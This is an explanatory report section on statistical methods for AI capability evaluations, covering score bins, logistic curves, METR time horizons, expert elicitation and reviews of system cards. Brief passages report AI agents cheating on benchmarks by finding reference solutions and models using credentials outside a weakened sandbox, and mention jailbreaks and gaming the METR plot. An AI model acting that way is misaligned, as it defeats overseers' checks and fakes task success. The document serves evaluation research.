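### Rounding a forecast and estimating a rate

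Grouping political forecasters' probabilities into a few categories makes them less accurate. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) coarsened 888,328 geopolitical forecasts to match common verbal expressions of probability, including some that current guidance recommends to intelligence analysts. The coarser versions were consistently less accurate. Barbara Mellers, one of the researchers, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that scales with too few categories discard the beliefs of the most accurate forecasters. Friedman added that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events.

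The same forecasting error raises the expected Brier score by a larger percentage for a rare event than for one with a 50% chance. If an event has a 1% chance, stating 5% raises the expected score from 0.0099 to 0.0115, or 16%. If the chance is 50%, an error of four percentage points raises it by less than 1%.

This result applies only partly to a small suite. The forecasters had already formed a probability for each event, and rounding made it less precise. Evaluators who have a rubric score instead of a probability must estimate each bin's rate from the outcomes, and finer bins leave fewer outcomes for each estimate.

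Suppose the outcome rate rises linearly from 0% at the lowest score to 80% at the highest, with runs spread evenly between them. Each of B equal bins then covers 1/B of the range, so ignoring the differences within bins loses 1/B² of the resolution that the exact rates would give. Two bins keep 75% of it and three keep 89%. But estimating a rate p from n runs adds p(1 − p)/n to the expected Brier score on new runs. For 60 runs, the two losses add up as follows.

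| Bins | Lost resolution | Cost of estimating the rates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.053 | 0.004 | 0.057 |
| 2 | 0.013 | 0.007 | 0.020 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.010 | 0.016 |
| 4 | 0.003 | 0.013 | 0.016 |
| 6 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.020 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.031 | 0.032 |

Three bins are best here, four are almost as good, and ten are worse than two. With 1,000 runs, eight would be best. A flatter relation would favour fewer bins. The earlier suggestion of two bins for 60 tasks was based on interval width. For predictive accuracy alone, a third bin is worth having if the score is as informative as it is here.

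### A logistic curve

A curve can reduce both costs because every run helps to estimate the rate at every score. The invented data include only bin counts, so assume for illustration that each run scored exactly at the midpoint of its bin: 0.175, 0.525 or 0.85. The best-fitting logistic curve is then

log-odds of usable work = −3.98 + 6.34 × score

| Score | Curve, with approximate 95% interval | Bin, with Clopper-Pearson interval |
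|---|---|---|
| 0.175 | 5% (1–20%) | 5% (0.1–24.9%) |
| 0.36 | 15% (6–33%) | 35% (15.4–59.2%) |
| 0.525 | 34% (20–51%) | 35% (15.4–59.2%) |
| 0.62 | 49% (33–65%) | 35% (15.4–59.2%) |
| 0.69 | 60% (42–75%) | 35% (15.4–59.2%) |
| 0.85 | 80% (60–92%) | 80% (56.3–94.3%) |

Readers asking about a run that scored 0.62 can use the curve to get an estimate for that score. The estimate's interval is 32 points wide, compared with 44 points for the middle bin.

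The curve also fits these counts almost perfectly, but a very different relationship between score and success rate could produce the same counts. Suppose one decisive rubric item makes the true rate 17% for scores from 0.35 to 0.60 and 80% for higher scores. If scores are spread evenly, the probabilities for the middle and high bins are still 35% and 80%, so the same counts would be typical. But the true rate at 0.62 is 80%, far outside the curve's range of 33–65%. The middle bin's interval is still correct for the bin as a whole. Individual scores might reveal the jump, although twenty runs in that range would give only weak evidence of it.

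### METR's time horizons

METR fits the best-known curve of this kind to AI evaluations. It uses the time a skilled person needs for a task in place of a score, and the outcome is whether the AI agent passes. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) sets out a model equivalent to

success probability = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the length of the task and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The remaining parameter, h, is the *50% time horizon*, the task length at which the agent should succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

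The suite had about 230 tasks, from one second to over 20 hours long, and each model typically attempted each task eight times. The curve summarizes these results as one number that readers can compare across models. METR also tested how well different curves predicted families of tasks left out of the fit. The best version used the same slope for every AI model, so sharing information across models also helped.

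A drawback of fitting a logistic curve is that results at one end of the scale can change the estimate at the other. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. When it altered the data so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, the horizon fell to 9 hours, even though the altered record was strictly better. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve takes longer to fall to 50%. In a table that groups tasks by length, failures on one-minute tasks couldn't change the row for ten-hour tasks.

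Long tasks were also scarce, and none took more than 30 hours. When METR removed the publicly available tasks, the same model's horizon fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of five machine-learning research tasks. For recent models, other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. METR argues that these changes generally stay within its confidence intervals and that the choice of tasks matters more than the choice of curve. The intervals are wide, however. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports one of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

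Bins can reveal where a curve fits badly. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique posted on LessWrong, compares the curve for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the model's success rates in ranges of task length. The model succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours and on none lasting two to four hours, while the curve put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes. The curve ran below the 95% interval in both the half-hour-to-one-hour and one-to-two-hour ranges. But the data contained only 14 samples between one and four hours, too few to show whether the drop to zero was real.

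A smooth curve can hide differences between tasks as much as a bin does. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks lasting 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR also warned on that page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR has since added much longer tasks, which should help with the shortage of tasks at the top of the scale.

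### Letting the data choose the steps

Isotonic regression, described earlier, uses the data to place its steps and assumes only that the outcome rate never falls as the score rises. With thousands of runs, the steps can follow a gradual rise or a sudden jump equally well.

With few runs, some steps become tiny. Take the 20 runs in the high bin on their own. The four lowest, from 0.71 to 0.74, were unusable, unusable, usable and unusable. Suppose the only other failure comes eighth among the remaining 16. The fitted steps are then

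- 0% for the lowest 2 runs
- 50% for the next 2
- 87.5% for the next 8
- 100% for the highest 8.

The 50% comes from one success in two runs. Clopper-Pearson intervals for these steps would have no coverage guarantee, as with bins merged by outcome.

*Venn-Abers prediction* builds on isotonic regression and shows where data are sparse. To predict a new run, it fits the steps twice, once with the run added to the data as unusable and once with it added as usable. The new run's rate in each fit gives a pair of probabilities. For a new run that scores 0.735, the two-run step becomes 1 out of 3 or 2 out of 3, so the pair is 33% and 67%. If all middle-bin runs had the same score, a new run with that score would get 7/21 and 8/21, or 33% and 38%.

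If the old and new runs are independent draws from one population, the method guarantees that the member of the pair matching the new run's true outcome is perfectly calibrated. Nobody knows which member that is until an expert judges the run, but the difference hardly matters when the two are close.

A policymaker would almost certainly misread the Venn-Abers pair "33–38%" as a confidence interval. The pair shows only how much one more run could move the estimate, so it is far narrower than the bin's Clopper-Pearson interval of 15.4–59.2%. The calibration guarantee averages over repeated studies with fresh data, so it does not limit the error in this suite. Venn-Abers prediction is better suited to software that must give a probability for each new run and has many judged runs to draw on.

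### Sharing information through a prior

A hierarchical Bayesian model estimates several related rates together and pulls each one towards the others. This is most useful for small groups. In the earlier example, experts approved 6 of 12 planning runs (50%) and 1 of 8 troubleshooting runs (12.5%) in the middle bin. Eight runs are too few to estimate a rate well, and the 35% rate for the whole bin also contains some information about troubleshooting.

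A simple version adds imaginary runs with a 35% success rate to each group. Adding ten to each gives 43% for planning and 25% for troubleshooting, while adding two gives 48% and 17%. A full model estimates how strongly to pull the groups' rates together from how much the groups differ, but two small groups provide little information about this, so the result depends largely on the choice of prior.

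In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) present a framework and software for such models, developed at the UK AI Security Institute, and recommend it especially for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. They demonstrate it with scarce data on GAIA, a 165-task test of AI assistants. On most tasks, AI models either passed every attempt or failed every attempt, and a beta-binomial model explained the results better than an ordinary binomial one. However, data were scarce only within each task, which had about ten attempts per AI model. The method could draw on all 11,650 results in the data set, so the demonstration is weak evidence that it works on a suite of 60 runs.

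Luettgau and colleagues argue that priors are a strength because researchers state them openly and others can criticise them. One of their examples shows why readers should do so. They compare a model's coding and reasoning results using a prior under which the two areas typically differ by about 0.1 in log-odds, or 2.5 percentage points near 50%. The estimates still came out at 47% and 84% because thousands of answers outweighed the prior. With 12 planning runs and 8 troubleshooting runs, the same prior would pull both rates to nearly the same value.

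If a statistical model pools across the three score bins as though they were interchangeable, it will pull the low bin's 5% up towards the suite's 40%, even though evaluators expect low-scoring work to succeed less often. The model should include the score itself, which requires assuming a shape for the relation between score and success rate. Pooling makes more sense across task families or successive versions of an AI model, where evaluators have less reason to expect a particular order.

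### Asking experts about harm

All of these methods need outcomes that someone has judged. Evaluators can count usable protocols, but they can't run attacks to count the casualties. When a decision depends on harm of that kind, expert judgement may be the only source of a numerical estimate.

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried this with Cybench, a set of computer-security challenges. They chose five tasks that had taken the fastest human team between 7 minutes and 5½ hours. For each task, they asked experts to estimate the chance that a cybercrime group would succeed in creating malware if it had access to an AI model that could solve that task but nothing harder. Forecasters in another study had put that chance at 25% without AI. The experts' estimates were 30–35% for the models of the time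 and 40–65% for a model that could solve the hardest tasks.

Only seven experts answered every question, and the researchers dropped two who had misunderstood what was being asked. The rest worked in two discussion groups that reached very different conclusions. For the fourth task, three experts in one group settled on 55–60%, while two in the other settled on 33%. More runs on Cybench would not settle that disagreement. The more worried group thought that many criminals lack technical skill and would gain a lot from such a model, while the other thought that isolated puzzles are a poor test of the messier work of building real malware.

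Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) extend the approach to a whole attack in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They estimate the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each step and the damage from a successful attack, first without AI and then with it. A simulation combines these estimates into results such as the probability that annual damage exceeds a given sum. Disagreements about individual steps can grow when the estimates are combined. If one group put each of three steps at 60% and another put each at 33%, their estimates of the chance of completing all three would be 22% and under 4%.

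To check the method, the researchers planted three false probabilities among twelve that an expert reviewed, and he objected to all three. They also used language models to simulate experts, and the simulated experts gave similar estimates from two benchmarks that test similar skills. Both checks show consistency rather than accuracy. The researchers acknowledge that two methods can agree and both be wrong, and they hope to register predictions before experiments that measure how much AI helps people.

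An elicited 90% interval describes what an expert believes, so it lacks the coverage guarantee of a binomial interval. A report could still combine the two, using a binned table as evidence for one step, such as whether a model produces a usable protocol, and expert judgment for the steps that nobody can test.

### Choosing a format and publishing the runs

| Format | Better choice when |
|---|---|
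| Bins with exact intervals | Readers disagree about how the score relates to the outcome, or don't trust the developer to choose a model, and each bin has about 20 independent runs or more |
| Logistic curve | Readers need a rate at a particular score and have evidence from earlier models that the rate rises gradually |
| Isotonic regression | The suite has many hundreds of judged runs and there is good reason to think the rate never falls |
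| Venn-Abers prediction | Software must attach a probability to each new run, using a large set of judged runs |
| Hierarchical Bayesian model | There are several task families, repeated runs or earlier models to borrow from, and readers accept the prior |
| Expert elicitation | The decision depends on harm that nobody can count in a test |

If developers publish the individual runs beside the binned table, readers can fit a curve or try a different prior themselves. For the invented suite, that means 60 rows, each with a task number, task type, attempt number, unrounded score and every expert's verdict. Readers could also see whether several runs came from the same task, which bin counts don't show.

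Developers can do this without releasing dangerous material. METR publishes its raw data and analysis code while keeping most of its tasks private. But *How to game the METR plot* argues that because the topic of each METR task is public, a developer could improve its result, perhaps unintentionally, by training on those few topics. Identifying tasks only by an anonymous number and a broad category would reduce this risk.

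With run-level data, critics can also search for the cut-off that makes a model look most dangerous. The table with bin boundaries fixed in advance should therefore remain the main result, and anyone who regroups the runs afterwards should present the new intervals as exploratory.

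## What published capability reports give now

No developer or institute seems to publish outcome frequencies by score bin. The two reviews of published reports described below stop in mid-2025, so a more recent system card could include them. In most of the examples that follow, developers publish either scores without a separately judged outcome or outcome counts without a score.

### System cards in late 2026

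The main result in a capability report is usually a verdict on whether the model met a threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) sorts the biology evaluations by whether they bear on the company's "High" or "Critical" threshold. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the verdicts that both models met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and the High threshold for biology and chemistry, and that only Astra met the High threshold for AI self-improvement. Readers can't tell from such a verdict how often a model's work was usable.

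Anthropic judged Claude Opus 5.5 to be below the threshold for novel biological weapons partly on qualitative grounds. The model had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in an earlier model.

Some cards do give counts. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, quotes extracts from Anthropic's November 2026 card, in which teams used Claude Mythos 5.2 on two long scientific tasks. Thirteen of 16 participants in one task and 14 of 16 in the other said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. If the participants answered independently, the exact 95% intervals are 54.4–96.0% and 61.7–98.4%. But teammates may well have answered alike, so the uncertainty is probably larger.

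Reports were also scored in the same exercise, and none so far has earned more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The yes-or-no answers can't be used to turn these scores into a binned table, because they cover whether people needed the model, not whether their reports were usable. A separate panel would have to judge usability, and any bin above 3 would be empty. thezvi also complains that readers don't know what higher number would have crossed the threshold.

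With a large suite, a percentage and a denominator can be nearly as informative as a count. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities. If it made one attempt at each, the count must be 1,638 or 1,639, and the exact interval is about 88–91%. If the 89.6% is an average over several attempts, readers can't recover the count.

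Anthropic also ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate the model. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios and Opus 5.5 in 3.3%. Even with this many scenarios, the gap is about four scenarios, which is too few to rank the two models.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives 95% confidence intervals for how often the model resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past its refusals). The explanation beside the results omits the method used to calculate the intervals. The method matters when refusal rates are near 100%, because Wald intervals can then be far too narrow. AI models wrote the jailbreaks, so those from the same model may resemble one another and form clusters.

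For attackers who adapt over several turns, OpenAI reports how often all *n* attempts against the model fail. The same measure would be useful in capability reports, because people who misuse a model can also retry.

Bio-Probe, an exploratory test in the GPT-6.2 card, has the two things a binned table needs, a score and an outcome that the score does not determine. According to OpenAI's description, quoted in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026), OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. The model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. This estimate is the score, and the laboratory result is the outcome.

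A binned table could therefore test whether the model's probabilities are calibrated, but three bins would leave too few results in each. If each bin held seven results, 3 supported hypotheses out of 7 would give an interval of 9.9–81.6%. Running the model more often wouldn't narrow the intervals, because it wouldn't produce more laboratory results.

### A published result for the top bin

Outside the system cards, one study comes close to publishing a single row of a binned table. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) took 3,810 runs that had received full credit on tests of AI agents and checked separately whether the agent had cheated, for example by finding the reference solution in a project's version history. Full credit is in effect the top bin, and cheating is the outcome.

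The study gives counts and 95% Wilson intervals, counting each task once however many runs passed it. On one programming benchmark, Claude Fable 5 cheated on 36 of the 49 tasks it passed, Fable 5.1 on 4 of 36, and GPT-6 Astra on 0 of 96. The Wilson and Clopper-Pearson upper limits for 0 of 96 are both about 3.8%.

The changing denominators show a problem that any binned comparison of models could have. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer tasks than Fable 5, and Fable 5 had cheated on 12 of those. When a model stops cheating on a task it can't otherwise solve, that task drops out of its top bin, so the two models' rows describe different tasks. On the 36 tasks that both models passed, Fable 5 had cheated on 24 and Fable 5.1 on 4, so most of the improvement was real.

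### What STREAM asks for, and what three reports gave

In STREAM, the proposed standard for chemical and biological evaluations, McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to report more than counts and methods. After consulting 23 experts, they recommend that developers state which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out. Developers should also give an example question, the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test and a comparison with human performance. They should say what evidence would overturn their conclusions and whether they registered those conditions in advance.

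The standard covers the quality of reporting, not of the evaluation itself. Its checklist doesn't include how often work with a given score succeeds, so a report could satisfy every item without making a score of 0.81 any easier to interpret.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) used the STREAM standard to score the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two analysts scored most evaluations independently, the full team of three settled disagreements, and the companies could comment. All three reports predate STREAM and were among the most detailed then available.

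When each criterion is scored on the best example from any of the reports, the developers together met 16 of 23 criteria at least partly, including 8 fully. Scores for individual evaluations were lower. The o3 report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test of laboratory protocols, and the Gemini report met at most 5 of 19 for any test. None of the three reports gave an example question, fully described how the evaluators elicited the model's best work, or stated concrete conditions that would overturn its conclusions.

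All three reports used versions of the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well models troubleshoot laboratory protocols. Only the Gemini report labelled its confidence intervals for this test, but it left out the human scores that the other two included.

The scoring rule can also make a large difference to scores on this test. OpenAI had o3 pick one correct answer per question, and o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later required models to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. If a binned report changed its scoring rule this way, runs could cross fixed cut-offs without any change in the model's knowledge.

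### Nine disclosures and a 22-field template

Kaur preliminarily reviewed nine documents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published between 2023 and May 2025. Only one result included both an exact count of harmful cases and an exact total: 4 of 328 prompts for Claude 2. None of the documents gave enough information to judge how far the outcomes depended on one another.

Her remedy is a template with 22 fields, which a developer would complete for each model and each category of harm when a red-team test finds nothing. The fields cover five subjects:

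- **The test:** the category of harm, the method of eliciting it, and what counts as one trial.
- **The counts:** trials, harmful outcomes, responses per prompt, the correlation between related responses, and the effective sample size.
- **The precision:** an exact upper limit, another that allows for clustering, the smallest difference the test was designed to detect, and the chance of detecting it.
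- **The strength of the evidence:** how often the procedure elicits harm from a model that poses an elevated risk and from an acceptable one, how well each trial separates the two, the resulting likelihood ratio, the ratio that the decision requires, and the strongest claim the test supports.
- **The reach of the result:** how far the prompts differ from real use, whether the result survives rewording and new kinds of attack, and whether the harm may be too rare for any feasible test.

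The *likelihood ratio* compares how probable a result is under two assumed harm rates. Suppose 520 independent prompts produce no harmful response. That result is about 14 times as probable if the harm rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%, so it is strong evidence for the lower rate. But it is only 1.3 times as probable at 0.05% as at 0.1%, so it is very weak evidence for the lower of those two rates.

Kaur asks for elicitation rates on both high-risk and acceptable models because a high success rate on high-risk models can mislead on its own. If a procedure elicits harm from 90% of high-risk models and 10% of acceptable ones, a single failure to elicit harm is nine times as likely with an acceptable model as with a high-risk one. If the procedure elicits harm from 85% of acceptable models instead, a failure is only 1.5 times as likely.

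The template has no field for a score. A developer using bins could fill it out once per bin, but the entries for reach and elicitation would be largely the same each time.

### A simulated network attack

The UK AI Security Institute tests whether AI agents can carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated network. Claude Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 runs in April 2026. In May, a later checkpoint of the model finished it in 6 of 10.

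| Version tested | Finished | Observed frequency | 95% Clopper-Pearson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 30% | 6.7–65.2% |
| Later checkpoint, May | 6 of 10 | 60% | 26.2–87.8% |

The observed frequency doubled, but Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.37, so chance could easily produce a gap this large. The later checkpoint would have needed 9 successes out of 10 for a p-value below 0.05. A study would need about 42 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 60%, by the power formula used earlier.

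These limits matter only for claims about rates. Three successes are enough to show that the April model can complete the attack. The intervals also apply only to this one network.

If the score were the number of completed steps and the outcome were finishing, the score would determine the outcome, because finishing means completing all 32 steps. Every bin that stops at 31 steps or below would show 0%, and a bin containing only 32 would show 100%. The score also determines the outcome in the office benchmark that counts any score of 0.8 or more as a success.

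The institute could separate the two by counting the steps completed halfway through the time allowed. A run with 12 steps at that point might or might not finish, so how often such runs finish would be informative. Or the institute could keep the final step count as the score and have security specialists judge a different outcome, such as whether a company's defenders would have noticed the attack. Either way, ten runs are enough for only one bin, because a bin with three runs and no successes would have an upper limit of 70.8%.

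### What a developer would have to record

Much of what a binned report needs is already in STREAM's checklist or in Kaur's template.

| Item | STREAM checklist | Kaur's template |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | Yes | Not listed |
| Number of tasks and of runs per task | Yes | Yes |
| How human judges worked and how well they agreed | Yes | Not listed |
| Whole-number count of outcomes | Not listed | Yes |
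| Interval | Any measure of uncertainty | Exact Clopper-Pearson limit |
| Yes-or-no outcome defined separately from the score | Not listed | Not listed |
| Whether the judges saw the scores | Not listed | Not listed |
| Bin cut-offs, and when the evaluators chose them | Not listed | Not listed |
| Unrounded score and verdict for every run | Not listed | Not listed |

A developer can't easily add the missing items afterwards. Once the judges have seen the scores, their verdicts can't be blind, and the guarantee doesn't hold if whoever chooses the cut-offs has seen the verdicts. An old evaluation is still usable if the developer kept the work, can find new judges who haven't seen the scores, and has someone who hasn't seen the verdicts choose the cut-offs.

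### Time, secrecy and small suites

Expert judging probably takes the most time. If two experts each spent two hours on every run of a 60-task suite, that would take 240 hours in total, or six working weeks. Outside testers often have less time than that. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio got access to the model on 26 October, received updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before release. More judges could share the work, but differences in their strictness would then be harder to detect.

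The Frontier Model Forum describes automated tests as quick and expert-led ones as slower but stronger evidence, so it makes sense for a developer to reduce the work by reserving binned reports for models that quicker tests place near a threshold. With a large suite, experts could also judge only a random sample of the runs in each bin. The interval is still valid as long as nobody picks the runs by looking at the model's work.

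Bukkapatnam and Karuturi describe a sequential test that can stop early, so it needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. But the ordinary Clopper-Pearson interval assumes that the number of trials did not depend on the verdicts, so a developer who uses such a test needs an interval designed for early stopping.

AI judges are cheaper still, and Luo and colleagues used them for all 3,810 runs. To check the judges, two of the researchers labelled 39 runs as legitimate, unearned or deliberate cheating. They agreed on 31, and the AI verdicts matched all 31. That is encouraging, but the exact interval for 31 out of 31 goes down to 88.8%, and the comparison excludes the eight runs on which the two researchers disagreed, which were probably the hardest to judge. The check also covered only agents' work on computer tasks, so it is weak evidence that an AI judge can tell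 whether a laboratory protocol would work.

A table of counts reveals little about how to make a weapon, so secrecy is less of an obstacle to publishing one than it seems, although a high success rate could draw malicious users to a model. The tasks, the rubric and a precise definition of "usable" are more sensitive. McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving such details to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and publishing its statement about them. For a binned report, that body could confirm that the judges were blind to the scores and that the cut-offs were set in advance.

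Small suites are harder to fix, because ten attempts at one network and 21 laboratory results each support only one bin, however carefully the evaluators judge them. The 1,829 vulnerabilities would support many more bins, but the published result has no score separate from the outcome. Anthropic could get one by having the model state its confidence in each vulnerability it reports, and could then count how often reports at each confidence level were correct.
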